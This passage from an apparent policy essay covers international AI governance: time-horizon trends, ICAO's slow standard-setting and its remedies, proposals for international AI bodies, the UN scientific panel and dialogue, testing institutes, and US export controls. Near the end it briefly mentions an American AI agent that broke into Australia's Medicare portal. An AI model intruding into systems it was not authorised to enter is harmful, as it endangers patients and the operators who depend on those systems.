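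It is also unclear how much improvement a hundredfold increase represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. These systems progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold increases in task length.

The trend may not last. Doubling every 3.6 months over the 116 months that the Council amendment took would mean growth of about five billion times. Actual growth was far lower because the doubling was slower for most of that decade. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown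 yet, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on METR's tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

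Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated task lengths are 33 and 41 times too long for real work at an 80% success rate. His comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar data, and everyday work differs from a benchmark in more ways than difficulty. Still, work in hospitals and airlines is more like the office work in his data than like the tasks in METR's test suite.

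The main weakness of the argument, however, is that sector standards rarely regulate anything that task length measures. A vehicle standard may limit braking distance, and a medical standard may limit how many heart attacks a device misses. Such limits are as useful for a model that can work for a week as for one that can work for an hour. But a standard's assumptions about how people use the system do go out of date. If its drafters assumed that a model answers single questions and a person checks each answer, the standard will fit badly once hospitals let the model run unattended for a day. Task length is a fairly good measure of how soon that could happen.

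### Where the time goes

ICAO's members deliberately built some of the delay into the process. The United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a paper for the 2022 Assembly, reproduces the resolution that governs the work. Under that resolution, states should have at least three months to comment on a draft and another three to register disapproval after adoption. ICAO should also amend each Annex no more than once in a calendar year, so that national rules stay stable. But the two waiting periods account for only six of the 32 months. Without them, a standard would still take more than two years, because most of the time goes into drafting the text and preparing to apply it.

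ICAO is short of experts, and so are the governments that receive its drafts. In a paper for the 2025 Assembly, the United States reported that ICAO's secretariat and expert panels were already at full capacity, and that the Council had acknowledged that it was difficult to get panels to finish their assignments. ICAO records that New Zealand and Australia presented a survey of Asia-Pacific states, many of which lacked the technical staff to deal with the volume of letters from ICAO. AI will make the shortage worse, because the few people who understand both machine learning and aviation can earn more in industry.

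ICAO works in six languages, and the resolution asks for timely translation of its technical specifications into all of them. ISO normally allows about two months to translate a draft before a twelve-week vote. Translation probably takes up a small part of the total time, but a delegation that receives a text late in its own language has less time to find problems in it.

A state has to turn an international standard into national rules before companies know exactly what they must build. In 2022 five industry and staff associations (ICCAIA, CANSO, IATA, IFALPA and IFATCA) told ICAO that manufacturers can start designing equipment only once those national requirements are in place. In their paper, *Phased Approach for SARPs Applicability*, they argue that ICAO has allowed more time for this in recent years but has otherwise kept the same process since the early 1950s.

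### The dates that airlines missed

ICAO's rules for finding aircraft in distress show how long the last step can take. ICAO created them in response to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in 2014, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The main rule applies to large airliners that receive their first individual certificate of airworthiness from 1 January 2024. When in distress, these aircraft must automatically transmit information that reveals their position at least once a minute.

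IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025), from the airlines' trade association, reports that ICAO had to revise this requirement twice, and that several states still granted exemptions. IATA also expected the industry to miss the January 2026 date for systems that warn pilots when a plane may run off the end of the runway. Airports had more than four years, until November 2024, to change how they rate runway strength, and some still missed the date. IATA blames ICAO for setting dates without checking whether the technology was mature and suppliers could deliver it. IATA's members pay for the equipment, so it has an interest in later dates, but governments would have had little reason to grant the exemptions if the equipment had been available.

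Rules for new technology have also been delayed. ICAO adopted standards for remotely piloted aircraft in 2024 (International Airport Review, *ICAO adopts new standards for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, 2024). In March 2026 the Council was due to postpone the date for applying the part on flight operations to match the rest of the rules.

The 2025 Assembly discussed these problems. Its Technical Commission supported realistic dates and feasibility checks before adoption, according to ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 25* (2025). The Executive Committee supported an American proposal to identify obsolete, redundant or overly prescriptive standards. The United States wanted outside consultants to do this, perhaps using machine learning, because the panels had no time. The committee added that any changes should go through the normal process, so even removing old rules may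 be slow. The secretariat also promised to label its letters by priority, a modest reform that a small aviation authority would still notice.

The members were mainly worried that new standards arrive faster than states and airlines can apply them, not that ICAO makes standards too slowly. The United States pointed to the large number of differences that states report between their own rules and ICAO's standards, and to a recent fall in ICAO audit scores. If ICAO doubled its output of standards on AI, many states would fall further behind.

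A standard on general-purpose AI would be especially likely to be applied late, because it would depend on model developers, which aviation authorities do not regulate. In 2022 the United States listed dependence on such organizations among the features that make a standard hard to apply on time, along with a need for equipment or tools that do not exist yet.

### Remedies and their costs

Goal-based standards, such as those in IMO's code for autonomous ships, are the most popular remedy, because an agency does not have to amend them for every new technology. ICAO likewise calls for "broad, mature and stable provisions" in its resolution. The distress rule is partly goal-based, since it specifies how often an aircraft must reveal its position but leaves the choice of equipment open. It was still delayed, because somebody had to design and certify that equipment. A goal-based rule saves the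 agency time but moves the detailed work to manufacturers and national inspectors. It is also less precise. Two inspectors can easily agree on whether a signal arrives every minute, but they may disagree about whether an AI system is "explainable", as IMO's code requires.

Another way to save time is to treat silence as agreement. IMO's experience is good evidence that this works. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, its main safety treaty, an amendment needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever entered into force. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. ICAO uses a similar method for its Annexes but not for the Chicago Convention itself, which is largely why enlarging the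 Council took almost ten years.

This remedy can count a government as agreeing to an amendment it never considered. Silence is a fair sign of agreement if a government has studied the amendment and has no objection, but the Asia-Pacific survey suggests that some governments are silent because nobody had time to read the letter. They may not find out what they have accepted until they have to apply it.

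**Fast-track approval** shortens the formal steps. In October 2025, after missing their deadlines for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts, and let a draft go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without the usual second vote. The first standard appeared a year later. The experts still had to answer comments from the enquiry, so some delay was unavoidable. But national bodies lost a chance to reject the final text, and smaller countries and consumer groups had less influence over the drafts that small groups finished. ICAO's resolution also lets its Council skip consultation if it considers action urgent, and approve technical specifications without consulting states as long as it gives them thirty days' notice. The second procedure might suit a test method for neural networks, but a decision about how many errors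 are acceptable should not be treated as a technical specification.

Regulatory sandboxes can open before the rules are ready. IMO similarly approved guidelines for ship trials almost seven years before it adopted the code. Britain's medicines and devices regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024 and used a handful of medical products, some based on language models, to find out where its existing rules did not fit. Regulators learn a lot from such trials, at little risk if the trials are small. But a sandbox gives permission to only a few companies in one country. It sets no rules for the rest of the industry, and other countries do not have to accept its results.

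Finally, an agency can write a short, stable standard that refers to a technical document maintained by another body. ICAO's Technical Commission supported this practice in 2025, provided that ICAO first checks that the outside document is fit for purpose. The agency still has to wait for the other body to produce the document. SAE and EUROCAE have been working on their standard for machine learning in aircraft since 2019, so ICAO could not have referred to it in time for the first applications.

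If a rule names a particular edition of a standard, the regulator has to amend the rule whenever a new edition appears. If it refers to whatever edition is current, updates apply automatically, but states have agreed in advance to text they have not seen, which company engineers may largely write. Many standards also cost money, so the public may not be able to read them. In 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's refusal to give access to four European standards, three of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law.

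None of these remedies creates more experts. Goal-based rules and outside references increase the demand for them, because a national inspector has to judge whether a manufacturer's own method is good enough. An agency that wants to move faster on AI would probably gain more from hiring a few machine learning specialists and lending them to small authorities than from removing another round of comments.

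### The case for slowness

Defenders of the present pace argue that an early rule can commit everyone to the wrong technology. One expensive example is the microwave landing system, which ICAO chose in 1978 to replace the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. International airports were supposed to switch by 1998, but satellite navigation developed so quickly that ICAO dropped the requirement in 1995. Most airports never installed the microwave system, and the old beams are still in use.

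The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most of the AI that regulators dealt with had a single purpose. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them before adopting the Act in 2024. If they had passed the draft quickly, they would have needed a second law almost at once.

But the landing system is weaker evidence for setting standards slowly than it looks. ICAO did not choose it in haste, and the plan stayed in place for 17 years. ICAO's mistake was to prescribe a technology rather than how accurately an aircraft must be able to land. Waiting longer would have helped only if ICAO had happened to wait until satellite navigation was ready. For AI, this supports goal-based rules more than delay.

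A second defense of consensus is that states are more likely to apply rules they have agreed to. When the majority at ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai pressed ahead despite strong opposition, the split left two versions of the telecommunication regulations in force among different states. Networks and aircraft have to work across borders, so for them a slower text that everyone applies is usually better than a quick one that divides states. But consensus does not guarantee that states will apply the rules. ICAO adopts its standards by consensus and still receives many notices from states that their rules or practices differ from the standards. Often these states lack the money or staff to do what they agreed to, and consensus does little to fix that.

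### Which AI risks cannot wait

A delay in agreeing standards does little harm where a regulator can refuse approval in the meantime, as with neural networks in aircraft, although passengers may wait longer for a useful safety device.

Slow standard-setting matters more where companies can sell a product until somebody forbids it. Health chatbots, note-taking tools and flight-planning assistants spread while committees discuss them. Most of the harm they do is gradual, and regulators can learn from it and correct it later. An agency can therefore publish nonbinding guidance first and turn the parts that work into a standard. In 2022 the United States suggested this sequence to ICAO, with recommended practices that could later become binding standards. However, patients and passengers bear some of the risk while regulators learn.

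Consensus may be just fast enough for the move to new encryption. If ICAO started work now on a common date for replacing weak methods in aircraft systems, and took its typical 32 months, states would have to apply the standard from about August 2029. That is 16 months before the deadline Britain's NCSC has set for the most important systems. But this schedule leaves no room for a postponement like the one that followed the distress rule, and older aircraft may need new equipment as well as new software. If someone published an attack on encryption in current use, the agencies could only pass on warnings.

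Consensus is far too slow for responding to a dangerous capability that a developer discovers during training, or to an agent that breaks into a health system. Responders have days or weeks, and a mistake may be irreversible. Even a six-month standards process would be too late for a particular model. The agencies could usefully agree in advance on rules that do not change with each model, such as whom a developer must notify, how soon, and who may order a halt. These rules might take years to negotiate, but they would still be current when adopted.

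## Proposals for filling the gap and what governments have accepted

Rules about whom a developer must notify and who may order a halt need an institution to administer them. Researchers and UN advisers have proposed several such institutions since 2023. Governments have so far accepted a scientific panel, a two-day annual meeting and a network of testing institutes, none of which can give orders to a developer. The US government can give such orders and did so in June 2026.

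### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detailed design for an International AI Organization, based partly on the sector agencies. The organization would certify how well a country regulates AI, much as ICAO and IMO audit governments instead of airlines or ships. The design also draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls.

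Suppose that a company in Brazil wants to train a large model and sell it in Europe. The system would work roughly like this:

1. The organization agrees on minimum standards with regulators, companies and academics. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a country must license any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, the companies that train such models, and any data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
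2. Brazil puts these standards into law and gives a regulator the staff to enforce them. The company has to describe its data, hardware and training methods before it starts, and the company or an outside tester assesses the model's risks.
3. The organization examines Brazil's laws and its regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough. It does not inspect the company unless Brazil asks it to, an option meant for governments that cannot afford technical staff of their own.
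4. Certified countries ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling advanced chips to those countries.
5. If Brazil stops enforcing the rules, it loses its certificate, and with it foreign customers and possibly its supply of chips.

In a stricter version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually find it hard to punish a partner that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the cost to the others. With the restrictions already in law, markets would close to the violator automatically, and a government that wanted to keep trading with it would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

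This design would apply to a model before anyone uses it, which no sector agency can do. It would protect trade secrets fairly well, because Brazilian officials rather than foreign inspectors would see how the company trains its model. ICAO and WHO would continue their present work, because a licence to train a model would not show that the model plans flights well.

Trager and colleagues point to the record of similar bodies. The share of countries complying with FATF's forty recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though a country can have the right laws and still catch few launderers. They also cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

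The weak point is the United States, where a June 2026 executive order on frontier models expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Under the sample standard, the organization would therefore have to refuse a certificate to the country with most of the frontier developers. Other members would have to give up American models and every product made with their help. They would struggle to identify those products, since software from almost any country may now contain code that an AI model wrote. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods, and they warn that the stricter version could unravel if one key market left.

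The design leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could settle the organization's structure within six months of a summit, but more than three years later the organization does not exist.

### Separate institutions for separate jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, first lists eight jobs that need doing. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building expert agreement about risks, developing frontier models, and giving people access to them. The other four are setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then groups these jobs into four institutions. It leaves open whether governments should create new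 bodies or extend old ones, so an existing agency could in principle take on some of the work.

| Institution | What it would do | Main difficulty | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Little settled research, and political pressure on the experts | The UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | States may not join, and standards may come too late | None worldwide |
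| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Access could spread dangerous abilities | None on this scale, though ITU provides some computing power |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | Developers may not open their models | The network of national institutes, mainly for testing methods |

The Governance Organization is close to Trager and colleagues' design and is the one that would fill the mandate gap. Ho and colleagues thought a small group of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first. They also expected the organization to have trouble defining what it would govern, because the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

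The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, by a group of research institutes in Europe and the United States, finds clear advantages to internationalising five areas: overseeing companies that supply computing power, tracing the origin of content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and procedures for managing risk. It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, bias and the distribution of chips. These findings support leaving much of AI governance to national and sector regulators. But the rating for chips is hard to reconcile with Trager and colleagues' proposed export restrictions, which need many countries to act together.

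### Limits on training

More recent proposals would restrict frontier development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used to train any model and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Today's safe applications would remain available, so the sector agencies could go on overseeing AI in hospitals and airlines. Because the parties would not trust each other, the agreement depends on tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them.

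Counting chips shows how much computation a data center could have done. If 1,000 chips could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of capacity, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, so Trager and colleagues' two thresholds are roughly consistent. But the count does not show whether the chips were used to train one large model or to answer customers' questions, and a company could split a training run among several smaller centers.

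*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several plans of this type, including Belfield's plan for an agency like the IAEA and a chip agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All need tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules during training.

A fixed cap would also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²³ in four years, which is below a cap of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that advances in AI could make it less effective.

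### What the UN has created

The UN's own advisers asked for much less, and did not propose a regulator. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI for a year, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN's page on the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The contents list of the report, published in 2024, sets out seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

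Governments acted on the first two proposals on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in Resolution 79/325. The standards database that ITU shares with ISO and IEC resembles the third proposal.

The scientific panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It cannot test models or demand documents from developers. Its mandate excludes military AI, and the panel interprets this exclusion as covering chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. The panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

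The panel has produced one report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which measure whether they work. It described existing forums, from standards bodies to AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a UN platform one promising way to hold a continuous discussion.

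The panel's reports are free and useful to a health ministry without AI specialists, but they are less useful for urgent decisions. The panel reported in July that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and by November METR had measured a faster pace. The panel warns that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act. It plans to publish shorter briefs between its main reports, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

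The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Participants can exchange views and experience but cannot adopt rules. The Dialogue's main product is a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

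According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on four points: AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, countries differ greatly in their capacity to develop and govern it, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute these points, which leave open who should examine a frontier model before release.

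The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate currently covers only that one further session.

UN agencies coordinate with one another voluntarily. An inter-agency working group led by ITU and UNESCO compares their work on AI, and in 2024 it published a white paper on the existing UN rules and institutions that could apply to AI. In 2025, ITU organized a conference on AI governance with 53 UN entities (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). Such contacts can stop two agencies from writing the same guidance, but they cannot settle a dispute between ICAO and ITU or give either of them a new power,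 because each agency answers to its own members. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

### The network of national institutes

The institutions with the most practical knowledge of frontier models are national. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members of an international network that began in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not among them. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI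 development. Members agreed to the change in San Diego, where Britain also became the network's coordinator.

The network has no treaty and cannot require a developer to submit a model. It has run joint tests to find out how institutes should measure AI. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes one that checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another that tested agents on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

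If two institutes test the same model and disagree, they have to find out whether the model, the test or the language caused the difference. The joint tests are valuable because regulators need that answer before they can accept each other's results. The tests do not certify anything, and no procedure sends the results to ICAO or WHO, although an aviation or health authority could use them to decide what it still has to test.

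### The American objection and the case for a universal forum

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel and its members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, along with Russia and China. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus.

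Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She said those regimes want controlled surveillance societies. She also objected that the UN had not chosen the panel's members transparently. Guterres replied that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese.

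The panel cannot recommend policies, so the charge of dictating does not fit it. The charge would be a more serious argument against a future regulator that gave every state one vote, because a majority could then make rules for companies that almost none of its members host or supervise. The United States prefers to work with governments it considers like-minded. In June 2026, it joined 34 other countries in signing a statement in favor of AI-led growth at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Working-level American officials did attend the Geneva Dialogue.

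Supporters of a universal forum point out that most countries took part in none of the main AI governance initiatives that the United Nations counted in 2024. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of leading AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch, and France invited five countries from outside the group, but most governments were not included. All of them could speak at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which its co-chair from El Salvador presented as a universal forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity at a time when countries have fewer other ways to cooperate.

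Having a voice does not bring countries money or access, however. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A universal forum would therefore probably spend more time on skills and infrastructure than on dangerous models. That would be reasonable for its members, but it would leave the mandate gap open.

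China is courting the same countries. In July 2026, 29 of them signed the agreement to create its World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw more display than clear commitments in the organization. They thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

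### Export controls and talks between two powers

The US government has meanwhile done some of what a frontier regulator would do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues point out that it states no purpose for the 30 days other than identifying the model as covered. A testing center within NIST has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it is unclear how these will connect with the arrangement under the order.

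On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It did so using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result de facto licensing, which seems fair, since a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nineteen days has good reason to treat a voluntary framework as compulsory. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

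Countries without frontier developers gain something from American testing without paying for it. If American officials find that a model gives unusual help with weapons and delay its release, they protect people everywhere. Time to repair software before a release can also help abroad, because hospitals and airlines in many countries run the same programs.

But that country has no say in what the officials look for, no right to see the results and no warning of a withdrawal. A foreign clinic or airline whose software relied on one of the models could have lost access to it overnight, and its own regulator could not have appealed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said many signatories of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access after the hold on Anthropic's Fable 5. Some companies are switching to Chinese models or combining them with American ones, which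 protects them from a decision in Washington but makes them depend on Chinese suppliers.

A security review in Washington is also unlikely to look for the failures that matter most in a rural clinic. The UN panel describes machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis in Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia. An American official could correctly clear the model behind such a tool as no threat to national security despite these errors.

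After a summit in September 2026, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two countries' presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

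An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network. The channel does not include Australia, even though an American AI agent did break into its Medicare portal.

### Three routes compared

An agency's mandate is easiest to widen when the agency can use powers it already has. The World Health Assembly could amend the International Health Regulations to require governments to tell WHO about any AI model that gives unusual help with a pathogen. The previous amendments took about fifteen months to enter into force after adoption. But the United States has left WHO, so the rule would probably not cover discoveries by American developers. ICAO could more easily require airlines' regulators to record which models their airlines depend on. These wider mandates would reach nearly every hospital and airline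 in the world, but they would reach developers only through the laws of the countries where those developers operate or sell. Giving an agency the right to inspect developers would require amending a treaty, which can take a decade.

A light coordinating hub would require less of governments, and no state would have to give up authority. It could keep a list of contacts available at any hour, pass the institutes' test results to aviation and health authorities, and compare incident reports from different sectors. With such a hub, somebody might have connected the clinic's missing allergy, the airline's closed airport and the failed emergency calls. The Centre for Future Generations lists two of the hub's main tasks, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, among the subjects that benefit from international coordination.

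The hub would have only the information that developers and governments chose to share, and it could not stop a release. In the Medicare case, a contact list would have removed only a small part of the delay. The hub would also need a host organization. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but the United States rejects its authority over AI. The network of institutes has American expertise, but its members do not include China or most of the countries that need help. The network could perhaps do the technical work while a UN office distributed the results, provided that the United States did not regard the arrangement as UN governance.

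A new body for frontier models would have the greatest reach because only it could act during training, and it would need the fewest parties. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that capacity. But a new body is also the least likely of the three routes at present. The American government rejects international authority over AI, each side would want proof that the other was complying, and much of the technology to provide it is unfinished.

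Other countries would have some leverage in such a negotiation because a few of them control critical inputs for AI chips. The Netherlands, for example, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. If these governments acted together, they could ask for test results and advance notice of withdrawals in return for helping to enforce a limit. So far they have mostly used their position to join American export controls, which keep chips from China but give nobody a right to know what American developers build with theirs.
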